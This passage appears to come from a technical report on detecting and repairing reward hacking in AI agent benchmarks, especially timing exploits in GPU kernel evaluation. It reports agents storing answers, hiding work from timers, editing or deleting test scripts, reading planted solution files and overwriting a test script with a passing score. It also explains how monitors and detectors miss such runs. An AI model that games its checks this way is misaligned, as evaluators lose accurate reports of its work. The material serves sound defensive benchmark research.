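| Make the task's files read-only | A third on condition 2 |
| Restrict low-level system operations | 2% |
| Block network access | 2% |
| Start each trial in a fresh environment | None |
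| Limit computing resources | None |

Only a separate verifier environment affected conditions 3, 4 and 6. These figures are based on which past episodes each measure would have made impossible, not on rerunning the agents. If one route was closed, an agent might have looked for another, so the actual benefit could be smaller.

The zero for fresh environments means that a reset alone did not block the exploits in any of the 178 packages. This is surprising, since leftover state is an obvious danger. The benchmarks may already have been resetting between trials, which would have left little to gain. The result is no reason to stop resetting, and it is not evidence about training systems that reuse an environment to save time. Multi-step SWE can't use a fresh environment for each step, because files have to carry over from one step to the next.

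No measure helped with conditions 5 and 7. Whether a timeout counts as a pass depends on how the framework handles a missing result, and isolating the verifier from the agent doesn't change that. The designer has to make every missing or incomplete result count as a failure.

### Distinguishing an exposed task from a hacked run

A task can have a weakness that a particular agent never uses. To test whether BenchShield can distinguish having a weakness from an agent exploiting it, Zheng and colleagues chose 60 tasks where the files alone could not show what the agent had done. They planned three runs of each: a known solution, an honest agent on a task with a weakness, and a replayed exploit. They were able to carry out 144 of the 180 planned runs.

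BenchShield classified 126 of the 144 runs and was right on 121 (96 percent). It left the other 18 unclassified because evidence was missing or contradictory. Counting those as errors would lower its accuracy to 84 percent. It never labelled an exploit as clean, but it wrongly flagged three honest runs.

For comparison, a language model was given only the task, the transcript of the agent's actions and the benchmark's result. It classified about 36 percent of runs correctly, missing 65 percent of the hacked runs and wrongly flagging 62.5 percent of the honest ones. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that transcripts don't contain enough information to identify hacked runs.

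That conclusion is too strong. The model was right 36 percent of the time, clearly worse than a coin toss, so it was picking up something, and reversing its answers would have made it right about 64 percent of the time. It may have used a different definition of reward hacking from the reviewers. It also judged a separate sample of runs, so the difference between 96 and 36 percent does not isolate what the infrastructure records add. Those records do contain facts that a transcript can lack, such as which files reached the verifier and where the framework read the score.

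BenchShield's structural check of these records takes under two minutes and uses no language model, so benchmark operators could run it on every submission. With the automated reviewers included, BenchShield cost $5 to $10 per run.

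## Detecting timing exploits

Designers usually check for timing exploits by comparing the score with what the hardware allows, then rescoring the same behaviour with the scoring check moved to a different point, and finally having a person read the whole record of the run. They can run the quicker checks, which may take only a line of arithmetic, on every result and save the slower ones for results that look suspicious. All three raise false alarms and miss real exploits, so designers also need to measure their error rates.

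### Physical limits

A program can't finish before the hardware has done the arithmetic and moved the data. This gives a lower limit on any honest running time:

minimum time = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

The formula takes the larger of the two times, not their sum, because a processor can calculate and move data at once.

Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. Each of the 4096² entries in the result needs 4096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion operations. At the H100's peak of about 990 trillion operations per second, that takes 0.139 milliseconds. Reading two matrices and writing one moves about 100 million bytes, which takes 0.03 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes longer than moving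 the data, so a genuine result can't take less than about 0.14 milliseconds.

The limit assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy all the time and that starting the kernel takes no time. Real kernels are slower, so the lab recommends a closer look even at a kernel that only just reaches the limit.

A program can hide part of its work and still pass a check against the hardware's peak speed. Suppose an honest kernel runs in 0.40 milliseconds, at about 35 percent of the H100's peak speed. If half its work were moved outside the measured interval, the measured time would be 0.20 milliseconds, still well above the limit of about 0.14 milliseconds. In general, a kernel running at a fraction e of peak speed can hide up to 1 − e of its work and still pass, so this one could hide 65 percent. Lin and colleagues note that a kernel can be 10 times faster than its PyTorch reference and still more than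 10 times slower than the hardware allows. Such a kernel could hide 90 percent of its work.

A legitimate program can also run faster than a calculated limit allows if the calculation rests on a wrong assumption. Lin and colleagues' tool counts operations from the shapes of the inputs and ignores their values, so it overestimates the work when the data contain repeats that a program can skip. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the program and the limit.

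The limit also depends on the number format. Processors do 16-bit arithmetic faster than 32-bit, so a 32-bit limit is too strict for a task that permits 16-bit answers. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses 16-bit limits and, to allow for measurement noise, raises an alarm only when a time is more than 10 percent below them. In the matrix example, the alarm is raised below 0.125 milliseconds.

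### Speedup alarms and programs that cheat on purpose

If nobody has calculated the hardware limit, a designer can compare the new program with the reference. KernelBench's evaluation code times both with the same clock and prints a warning if the new program is more than 10 times as fast. The accompanying guide, KernelBench's *Evaluation*, recommends suspicion of any speedup above 2, which it calls "highly unlikely" for any program.

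A kernel that actually runs at the reference's speed triggers the warning only if it hides more than 90 percent of its work from the timer. If it hides half, it appears twice as fast and triggers no warning. The warning also doesn't change the measured speed or the passing result, so a training program that ignores warnings would still reward the exploit.

The speedup alarm and the hardware limit test different things. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) across their benchmark between a kernel's speedup over the reference and its distance from the limit. How large an honest speedup can be depends on how slow the reference is.

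To test these defences, KernelBench includes three programs that cheat on purpose:

- One allocates space for its output and returns it unfilled, in the hope that the reference's answer is still there.
- Another sets all its inputs to zero and returns zeros, so that a reference run on the same inputs afterwards would agree with it.
- The third multiplies two 4096 × 4096 matrices on a second stream, outside the measured interval.

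The evaluator has to reject the first two as incorrect and raise the speedup warning for the third. The last requirement is flawed because, according to the test's comments, the evaluator should wait for all streams and so measure the true time. An evaluator that did so would find no excessive speedup and would fail the test. A better version would accept either a warning or an accurate time.

Three programs cover only a few of the known exploits. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collects 15 strategies from public reports of KernelBench hacking, 11 of them aimed at the timing and correctness checks. Each strategy comes with a short demonstration and the assumption it breaks. A language model must then build a working exploit from the description, which tests whether a repair blocks the general strategy and not just one known program.

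### Moving the check

The physical limit and the speedup alarm both depend on a score being implausibly good. Moving the check works on ordinary scores as well. The designer keeps the agent's behaviour fixed, reads the state k steps later or earlier, and compares the rewards:

change(k) = reward read at t + k − reward read at t

This extends the counterfactual test from the first section, which recomputes the reward only at the intended moment. Recomputing it at several moments helps when the designer isn't sure which one is intended.

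In the valve example, the program reads the valve at steps 10, 20 and so on, and an agent that closes it only for those steps earns 190. If the designer replays that agent's recorded actions but reads the valve one step earlier each time, the valve is open at all ten readings. The agent earns nothing from them and still loses 10 for closing the valve, so its total falls to −10. An agent that holds the valve closed throughout earns 100 under both schedules. The test must use recorded actions because an agent trained on the new schedule would learn to close the valve at steps 9, 19 and so on.

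An honest score should barely change because most tasks ask for a result that lasts. A repaired program still works a minute later, and a robot that walks steadily covers about the same distance in the next ten seconds. Some honest scores do change, for several reasons:

- The task is about a particular moment, such as catching a ball or crossing a line before a deadline.
- The environment changes by itself, as when a website logs the user out or a price goes up.
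- An earlier reading catches honest work before it is finished.
- The measurement is noisy, so even two readings of the same thing differ.

A large change is therefore a reason to look at the run, and the designer still has to decide what the task required.

A small change doesn't prove that a run is free of exploits either. If a background process overwrites the score file, every later reading gives the same false score, and only an earlier reading reveals the overwrite. If the program reads a stale copy, reading earlier or later may return the same old value, so the designer has to force a fresh read. The designer also has to move the right reading, which for Twinkle's stored answers was the start of the clock, not the end.

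### Comparing two clocks

When an evaluator times code, the equivalent check is to time the same program with a second clock. One clock might use events in the main stream, while the other stops only after the whole graphics processor has finished. In the earlier example of 10 milliseconds of work on a second stream, the first clock reads 0.1 milliseconds and the second clock reads 10. KernelBench users can make this comparison because it offers several timing methods, including stream events and an end-to-end measurement from the main processor.

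Short kernels are harder to check because waiting for the whole processor itself takes time. In the GPU MODE repair, this wait raised a legitimate program's measured time elevenfold. A designer who took that increase as proof of hidden work would have rejected the program.

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a large trial of the two-clock test. It timed each kernel with and without full synchronisation, alternating the order so that gradual changes in the machine affected both measurements. Its test flags a kernel if the synchronised time is at least three times the unsynchronised time, the gap is at least 0.05 milliseconds, and the statistical uncertainty is small enough to rule out a ratio below 3.

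Across 577 cases, the median ratio was 1.09, 95 percent of the ratios were at most 1.26, and the highest recorded ratio was 1.75, so the check raised no alarms. But it also failed to flag a test program that Li and colleagues ran, which was designed to hide its work on another stream. They found no timing violations in 716 cases, including 241 kernels from CUDA-L1, but this is weak evidence that there were none because the check missed the test program.

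The next table compares the alarms for the 0.40-millisecond matrix multiplication, assuming that the reference takes equally long, the second clock works as intended, and there is no noise.

| Work hidden | Measured time | Below the hardware limit of 0.139 ms? | More than 10 times as fast as the reference? | Second clock at least 3 times the first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 ms | No | No | No |
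| 50% | 0.20 ms | No | No | No |
| 70% | 0.12 ms | Yes | No | Yes |
| 95% | 0.02 ms | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three alarms miss the program that hides half its work. A threshold of 1.8 on the second clock would catch that program, and none of the recorded ratios would have triggered an alarm. But the deliberate cheat gave no signal, and the reason would still be unexplained, so a designer should first check that the second clock detects a known exploit.

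Running kernels in isolation also matters for this check. It raised 114 alarms in an earlier batch where kernels shared a process. When Li and colleagues ran those kernels in isolation, the median ratio was 1.000 and the highest was 1.046, so the kernels themselves probably didn't cause the alarms.

Li and colleagues also measured the noise by timing the reference program against a second copy of itself. The two times should match, but in 394 of the 577 cases they varied too much, so Li and colleagues withheld the speedup. Only 17 percent of references that ran for less than half a millisecond passed this check, compared with 57 percent of those that took 2 milliseconds or more. The experiments ran on a shared machine without a fixed processor speed, so a dedicated machine might give more consistent times. Longer tasks should help too, and version 0.1 of KernelBench enlarged many of its problems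 so that they take between 1 and 15 milliseconds.

Another published use of the moved check examines the output instead of the clock. G-structure's output fingerprint, proposed in the discussion of nataliakokoromyti's repair, compares the answer when a call returns with the answer at the end. This catches a program that writes the correct answer after the call returns but before the evaluator reads it, which a single check can miss.

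### Reviewing trajectories

Someone has to read the code or the transcript to find out what an agent did, because neither a physical limit nor a moved check shows this. The practical problem is choosing which runs to read, and METR tried two ways. For RE-Bench, its AI research tasks, METR's staff inspected runs with unusually high scores. This doesn't work for HCAST, its general software tasks, because no score can exceed 1 and many tasks are pass or fail, so METR had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the transcripts and report suspected cheating. Both methods flagged many honest runs, so people reviewed the flagged ones by hand.

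A high-score filter can't find hacking attempts that failed. When METR's staff read every o3 run in the three task groups where the filter had found hacking, they found far more cases.

METR also compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found the same two hacking runs, the monitor alone found two more, and the filter alone found one. Capture-recapture can use these numbers to roughly estimate how many hacking runs both methods missed. Biologists use this technique to estimate animal populations by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch.

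The monitor found 4 runs, and the filter found 2 of those 4. If the filter finds half of all hacking runs, then the 3 it found in total are half of 6:

estimated total = 4 × 3 / 2 = 6

The two methods together found five different runs, so the estimate of 6 implies one more that neither found. METR does not make this calculation. The sample is so small that if the methods had shared one run instead of two, with each method's total unchanged, the estimate would be 12. The estimate also assumes that a run found by one method is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Blatant exploits are probably easier for both methods to find, which would make 6 too low.

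In a pilot with OpenAI, METR tested a classifier that also read o3's private reasoning. OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries and returned the 15 most suspicious, plus 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR's reviewers confirmed that the flagged cases contained reasoning about reward hacking. But ten random cases are too few to show how much the classifier missed. If a tenth of the remaining queries contained hacking, a random sample of ten would contain none about a third of the time.

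Reviewers also have to agree on what counts as reward hacking. In one programming task, o3 often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them, although no answers were stored. METR counted this behavior because training might have instilled it, but acknowledged that it wasn't clearly cheating.

Timing exploits are hard to recognise because extra streams and stored results also have legitimate uses. o3 disabled a timer and explained this in a comment, but an agent that learns an exploit from scores alone may leave no explanation. Records from outside the transcript can help. BenchShield uses such records and was right on 121 of the 126 runs it classified.

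Designers can also have all the code reviewed when the programs are short. CUDA-L1's checking model inspects code only after a jump in reward, whereas *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, independently judge all 453 kernels that still seemed fast after a fairer baseline and hidden tests were applied. The audit confirmed that six of these kernels, or 1.3 percent, were hacks.

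### Measuring the detectors

A designer can measure how often a detector is wrong only on runs whose correct label is known. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three kinds of detector on 154 hard programming problems. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a solution file, the visible tests and the script that ran them. It could edit all of these, so cheating was easy. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

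For their first detector, Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten tests per problem and flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. It flagged 14 programs. Seven were reward hacks, such as storing the expected answers in the code, and three used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts, three of which were correct but exceeded the six-second limit only on a large hidden test. The detector missed three of Claude Code's shortcuts because they passed every test, and it also missed hacking attempts that failed visible tests.

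A second detector flagged changes to the test files. Gemini CLI deleted the test script in five runs, but only after its program had passed, so the deletion did not help its score. In another run, it edited the script to remove the time limit. Gabor and colleagues counted this edit as hacking, although the submitted program was correct and would have passed anyway.

The third detector was a language model that read the problem and the final program. Human reviewers labelled 12 of 308 runs by Codex and Claude Code as hacking. GPT-5, used as the detector, missed 2 of those 12 and wrongly flagged 3 other runs. Four of these five errors came from nine problems with faulty tests. One such problem had many valid answers, but its test accepted only the pair (20250126, 1), so an agent could hardly pass without copying that pair.

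These results probably make the language model look better than it is. People reviewed only the 27 cases that at least one detector had flagged, along with a few spot checks, so a hack that every detector missed would count as honest. Contest programs are also short and have a clear purpose. The first two detectors would miss a kernel that hides its work on another stream, since it returns correct answers and leaves the test files alone.

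### False alarms

A detector that judges most runs correctly can still be wrong about most of the runs it flags. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which 18 of 789 runs contained reward hacking. The monitor missed 16.7 percent of hacking runs and wrongly flagged 4.6 percent of honest ones. At those rates, it would flag about 15 hacking runs and 35 honest ones, so three in ten flags would be correct. Giving every flagged run a score of zero would penalize more honest runs than hacking runs.

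Honest optimisations are especially likely to set off such alarms, because they often resemble hacks. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* is one participant's account of a METR contest to write a fast running-total kernel. One submission differed from earlier ones by a standard setting for overlapping memory access with computation. The reviewing model classified the code as legitimate, but the system still rejected it for reward hacking. The program scored about 423,000 elements per second, slightly below the participant's own baseline of 430,000, so an alarm based on speed would not have flagged it.

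### Planting a known exploit

Another way to get reliable labels is to build an exploit into the environment and record whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced this method with text games. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied it to 89 command-line tasks. They added an "admin" folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and a file watcher that logged every access to them. The verifier read the log after the agent finished.

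Five agents attempted every task under each of five prompts. Of the 2,225 runs, 2,183 finished, and agents opened the planted files in 359 of the finished runs (16.4 percent). The table shows the share for each prompt.

| Agent | No warning | "Avoid hacking vulnerabilities" | "There may be an information leak" | "Do not access solution or test files" | "Don't read admin/" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
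| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

*The column headings shorten the prompts.*

For four of the agents, the vaguest warning roughly halved how often they opened the forbidden files, and naming the files brought the rate close to zero. Roth and colleagues consider the vaguest warning the most realistic case, because a designer who knew about a leak would close it. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often after that warning than without it, but the difference is small enough to be chance. METR found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one of its tasks.

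Specific rules can also leave loopholes. In one run, GLM-5.2 executed the scripts in the forbidden folder, then reasoned that the rule prohibited only reading them.

Roth and colleagues call their detector "sound but not complete". Every flag corresponds to a real access, but an agent that cheats in some other way counts as honest, so the rates are minimums for reward hacking as a whole. An access is not always a deliberate hack, though, because an agent that searches every file in the project would also open the planted ones, as happened with the secret files in Ghosh's task. The notice in the folder, as printed, describes the contents but does not forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them.

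An exploit's location affects when agents find it. Half of the first accesses after the vague warning came in the first quarter of a run, but the median first attempt in the trajectories Zheng and colleagues reviewed came 60 percent of the way through. An agent sees a folder of answers as soon as it lists the files, but it takes longer to discover a weakness in the verifier.

The hacking rate depends even more on the kind of exploit. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on EvilGenie and on ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions. The models hacked at most 2 percent of the time on EvilGenie and 78 to 100 percent of the time on ImpossibleBench. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four on the planted folder and least often on ImpossibleBench. A low rate on any of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would exploit a timing gap.

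A designer could measure how many timing exploits a monitor catches by planting a timing gap. The benchmark the agent sees would use a clock that misses work on other streams, while a second, accurate clock would run where the agent can't reach it. The designer would count a run as an exploit if the two clocks differed by more than they do in honest runs, then check how many of those exploits the monitor found.

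## Closing timing gaps

A designer who has found a timing gap can usually choose between several repairs. Each suits certain kinds of gap, has drawbacks, and can fail in its own way.

| Repair | What it closes | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent and wait for outstanding work | Work done after the clock stops, unsettled states | Idle processors | It misses work it doesn't know about, or waits forever |
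| Score a snapshot | Changes after the check | Time and storage for each copy | It freezes an unfinished state, or leaves out remote data |
| Stamp readings and reject old ones | Stale reads | Repeated or discarded work | Old data gets a new stamp |
| Reward a whole interval | Changes between readings | More readings | An average hides a brief violation |
| Check at unpredictable times | Behaviour timed to a known check | Noisier rewards | The agent learns to recognise a check |
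| Clear memory and state between runs | Leftover answers, work done before the clock starts | Set-up time | One store of data survives |
| Count timeouts and crashes as failures | Missing results that count as passes | Honest runs lose points on slow machines | The framework repeats or drops such runs instead |

### Waiting or copying

The scoring program needs a complete list of the processes that can affect the reward so that it can wait for all of them. A kernel evaluator that waits only for the streams on its list can score a kernel before work on other streams finishes. The wait also needs a time limit, because some processes, such as a web server in a container, are meant to keep running.

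The resulting slowdown depends on how many processes the program waits for. *EnvPool* (2022) describes software that runs many simulators in parallel. The software can wait for every simulator to finish a step, or return results as soon as the first few are ready while the others keep running. The table shows its measured speed in Atari frames per second, with random actions and no learning.

| Machine | Waits for every game | Doesn't wait | Speed lost |
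|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, 12 cores | 37,396 | 49,439 | 24% |
| Workstation, 32 cores | 133,824 | 200,428 | 33% |
| Server, 256 cores | 427,851 | 891,286 | 52% |

Every game waits for the slowest one, so the slowdown grows with the number of games. Training as a whole slows less than simulation, because it also includes time spent learning. If simulation took half of the training time before waiting was added, waiting on the server would reduce overall training speed by about 35 percent.

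Most of this waiting does not help prevent timing exploits, because each Atari game computes its own reward at the end of its own step, whether or not the other games have finished. A reward calculation only has to wait for the processes that contribute to that reward.

*Part II* (2025) describes ROLL Flash, a system for training language-model agents that lets the model continue with other runs while one environment is still responding. This cut training time from 10.22 to 8.32 hours on software tasks and from 13.37 to 8.44 hours on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. In simulations with an average response time of 10 seconds, most of the speedup came from uneven delays. Training steps ran 1.16 times as fast when the standard deviation was 1 second and 2.46 times as fast when it was 10 seconds.

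With a snapshot, the environment can continue while the verifier examines the copy. This saves the time spent checking but not the time spent settling, because a copy of a half-saved file is still half-saved:

pause when scoring in place = settling time + checking time

pause with a snapshot = settling time + copying time

A snapshot is therefore faster whenever copying takes less time than checking. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how long it takes to copy sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which agents run code. E2B, an existing sandbox, took 1,072 milliseconds. Their own system, which records only changes since the last copy, took 10.83 milliseconds. The next table combines these measurements with invented figures for settling (2 seconds) and checking.

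| Check | Pause when scoring in place | Pause with an E2B snapshot | Pause with a DeltaBox snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one value, 0.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.07 s | 2.01 s |
| Run a test suite, 30 s | 32 s | 3.07 s | 2.01 s |

Copying state after every step would slow fast simulators much more. On the laptop used to test EnvPool, each core runs about one agent step per millisecond, so an 11-millisecond copy after every step would make it roughly twelve times slower. The slowdown would be smaller for a game, which has less state to copy than a sandbox, but waiting for every game reduces speed by only 24 percent.

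Snapshots can introduce their own timing gaps. If the program copies the files at one moment and the memory at another, the snapshot contains a state that never existed. DeltaBox avoids this by copying both after the agent finishes an action and making the snapshot available only once both parts are complete. DeltaBox can't copy or undo changes to a remote database. Restoring a snapshot that includes running processes resumes them, so a leftover process could overwrite the score in the copy. The designer can prevent this by ending the agent's processes first or copying only the files.

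### Stamps, intervals and unannounced checks

A program can recognise a stale reading if each reading has a version number. In DeltaBox, every snapshot or restore gives the file system a new number, and each open file stores the number that was current when the system last looked up that file. If the two numbers differ, the system looks the file up again before using it. If they match, the comparison adds almost no overhead.

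ROLL Flash records which version of the model started each training run. It accepts only runs that started at most α versions before the current one, where α is a limit the designer sets. In one configuration, training was 64 percent faster with a limit of 2 than with a limit of 0, which accepts only runs started under the current version.

That timestamp dates only the model, so a run can pass even if its reward came from an old cached page. Adding a timestamp when the page arrives doesn't fix this, because an old cached page would get a new timestamp. The timestamp has to come from the system that holds the original data.

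If the reward depends on a whole interval, an agent no longer benefits from meeting the condition at only one reading. The designer must still choose how to combine the readings. Suppose a robot must keep a cup upright for 100 steps, but it spills the cup at step 60 and stands it up again at step 61. The robot gets 99 percent of the full reward if the readings are averaged, but nothing if the reward is the lowest reading. Using the lowest reading matches the task better, but an untrained robot that spills the cup at some point in every attempt always gets zero and has nothing to learn from.

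Unannounced checks make holding the valve closed the best policy in the example from the first section, but they also make the reward noisy. An agent that holds the valve closed for all 100 steps loses 100 points and gains 20 for each check. With a 1-in-10 chance of a check at each step, it is checked 10 times on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Its total averages 10 × 20 − 100 = 100 points, with a standard deviation of 3 × 20 = 60, so a single run can easily score 40 or 160. The average score over 100 runs has a standard deviation of 60/√100 = 6.

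The designer could instead check exactly ten of the 100 steps, chosen at random, which gives the honest agent 100 points every time. But if the agent can tell when a check has happened, it can open the valve after the tenth check and leave it open for the rest of the run.

### Clearing state and handling missing results

Clearing stored answers works only if it covers every place where they could remain, including files, program memory, graphics memory, running processes and remote accounts. Twinkle's stored eigenvectors remained because the evaluator cleared only the graphics processor's cache.

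The verifier also leaves material behind, such as temporary files from its tests. DeltaBox takes a snapshot before the tests, runs them, and restores the snapshot once it has the result. Taking and restoring the snapshot takes about 13 milliseconds in total, compared with about 1.5 seconds for E2B.

Clearing the cache can also expose data at the wrong moment. GPU MODE's PyGPUBench keeps each kernel's inputs in a hidden part of graphics memory and copies them into place just before the launch. The copying leaves the inputs in the processor's cache, which would make the kernel look faster, so the library has to clear the cache after the inputs are visible. To stop a program from computing its answer during the clearing, the library puts wrong values in less than 1 percent of the input and corrects them only after the cache is cleared, so any answer computed earlier is wrong.

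Counting timeouts as failures is easy to implement, but it also penalises agents that are merely running on slow machines. *Part II* reports that most runs take seconds while some take minutes, because of slow start-up and network delays. A designer may want to repeat runs that failed for these reasons, but an agent that can cause such a failure could use it to get another attempt. If an agent with a 50 percent chance of passing stalled whenever it was about to fail, one repeat would raise its chance to 75 percent. The framework should repeat a run only if records outside the agent's control show that the machine caused the failure.

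Dropping slow runs carries a similar risk. ROLL Flash can start more environments than it needs and stop when it has enough finished runs, which saves a further 7 to 16 percent of training time. If an agent stalled its losing runs, they would be more likely to miss the cut-off and be left out of the training data. Counting unfinished runs as failures would prevent this, but it would also penalise runs that were slow for other reasons.

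### How kernel benchmarks measure speed

AgentKernelArena, a benchmark from the chip maker AMD, combines several of these repairs. Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernelArena*, describe its procedure. The framework copies the task into a separate workspace and times the original kernel. The agent then edits and tests the code for up to an hour. Only after the session ends does an evaluator compile the result, check its answers and time it, in that order. A kernel that fails either of the first two steps gets a speedup of zero:

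score = 20 if it compiles + 100 if it is correct + 100 × speedup if it is correct

These steps stop an incorrect kernel from earning points for speed, but the score has no upper limit, so its reliability still depends heavily on accurate timing. A correct kernel that really runs 2 times faster earns 320 points, while one falsely timed as 50 times faster earns 5,120.

AMD's *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena* (2026) describes two common ways to time kernels. Both start with 10 untimed warm-up runs. For kernels in Triton, a Python-based language, the framework records a CUDA graph that repeats the kernel for about a millisecond, then times 100 replays of the graph and averages the results. For most kernels in HIP, AMD's own language, it places one start event before 100 runs and one stop event after them, then divides the elapsed time by 100.

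Repeating timed runs reduces random error but can still allow both exploits from the GPU MODE contests: storing answers during the warm-up and combining many calls into one launch. Designers can prevent both by using a fresh input for every timed run and checking every answer.

The timing method can create a false speedup even without an exploit. A graph removes most of the time needed to launch a kernel. Suppose a kernel takes 5 microseconds to launch and 20 to run. Timing the original with events and the new version with a graph then gives a speedup of 1.25, even if the code is identical. AgentKernelArena can mix methods this way because it falls back on events when a graph fails to record. It logs the method used for each version, and AMD advises treating mixed results as suspect.

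AMD's *AgentKernelArena release notes* (2026) report that version 0.2.0, from July 2026, moved the timing and correctness code out of files the agent can edit, but warn that the separate workspaces are not security sandboxes. Separating the files prevents accidental interference with the evaluator and simple edits to it, but not a determined attack.

An optional module tests kernels on new input shapes, such as those with dimensions that aren't powers of two. Younesian and colleagues found that optimised versions of existing kernels mostly still worked on these shapes, but many kernels written from scratch had the old shapes hard-coded and gave wrong answers. According to AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026), users must run this test by hand after the main run, so training an agent on the ordinary score doesn't reward kernels for passing it.

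*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) routinely cycles through several inputs during its timed runs, so a program that returns the previous answer fails. The final grade uses a secret random seed that was not used for the agent's practice scores. But if inputs repeat within a grading session, a program like Twinkle's could still reuse its stored answers.

Running the timer in an isolated process protects it from a submission that rewrites Python functions. PyGPUBench starts a new process for each benchmark and writes the results to a file whose name it deletes before the submission runs. The submission and the timer still share that process, because GPU events must be recorded in the process that launches the kernel. GPU MODE accepts this because it assumes a language model is unlikely to write a sophisticated low-level attack. That assumption looks weak, since two submissions in HPCAgent-Bench's CPU tests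 carried compiled GPU code and ran it on a GPU they weren't supposed to use.

### Automated repair

Language models can search for these faults and patch them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* presents BenchJack, a system built on a coding agent. BenchJack studies how a benchmark computes its scores, looks for eight kinds of flaw, and builds an exploit that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws in 10 benchmarks, and its exploits worked on nearly every task in nine of them.

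A second agent then patched each benchmark. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked again, only four of the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. Many of the other patches were for benchmarks where the agent and the evaluator share an environment. Editing the evaluator's code doesn't separate the two, so the designer has to move the verifier out of the agent's environment.

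On the four benchmarks with better designs, three rounds of attacking and patching brought the share of hackable tasks below 10 percent, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. These four had already done well in the single round, so they aren't representative of the ten benchmarks. BenchJack supplied both the attacks and the measurements, so a task counted as unhackable if BenchJack couldn't hack it.

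*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* adds a check that honest solutions still pass. A "hacker" model, which can read the verifier's code, gets up to three attempts per round to pass the verifier without solving the task. A "fixer" edits the verifier to block any exploit that works. A "solver" then attempts the task honestly, and the system discards the patch if the solver fails. Fixers share general repairs between tasks.

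The loop ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Stronger models then attacked the results without seeing the verifier. For some attacks, they received descriptions of exploits that others had published.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, published exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, own ideas, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, own ideas, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
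| Terminal-Bench, published exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench, own ideas, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |

Repairs to KernelBench included waiting for all streams to finish, varying the warm-up, using unpredictable inputs, and running the reference and the submission in separate processes. Separate processes matter because speedup is the reference's time divided by the submission's, so an agent can raise it by slowing the reference. One hacker made the reference do extra work before each timed call and reported a 93,862-fold speedup.

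An attack counted as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12. A program that hid half its work would look only twice as fast, so it would count as blocked. The zeros therefore show that the large exploits stopped working, but the clock could still be inaccurate.

Repairs to Terminal-Bench did not stop a published timing attack in which the agent leaves a process running that waits for the test script to appear, then replaces it with a line that writes a passing score. The attack succeeded in 87 percent of attempts before the repairs and 73 percent afterwards, the highest rate of the eight published attacks both times. Because the attack replaces the test script, it also removes any defence inside it. Ending the agent's processes before the script appears, or running the verifier in a separate container, would keep those processes from changing the script.

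The KernelBench experiment showed why the solver was necessary. To save time, the experiment used the reference program as its solver instead of a language model. The patches blocked a standard way of loading custom code that the reference program never uses, so the final verifier rejected every honest solution in the test. A fixer then made one more edit, which restored the pass rates to 98 percent for Gemini and 92 percent for Claude while still blocking the attacks. On Terminal-Bench, where the solver was a language model, the honest pass rate still fell from 76 to 65 percent.

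The experiments cost about $5,000 in model fees, much less than patching hundreds of tasks by hand would cost. Some tasks can't be fixed this way. For example, one requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

### Whether patches hold against newer models

The KernelBench repairs also worked against models stronger than the one that produced them, which is good evidence that they block general strategies and not just one model's habits. But even stronger models have appeared since that study, and its test was easier for the repairs to withstand than training would be. The attackers were not told whether their programs had worked, and the researchers scored the same programs against every version of the verifier. An agent in training gets a reward after every attempt, so it can adapt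 to a patch.

The sample is also too small to rule out rare successes. Zero successes in 49 independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent. Training can involve many thousands of attempts, so even a rate of 0.1 percent would give an agent enough examples to learn from.

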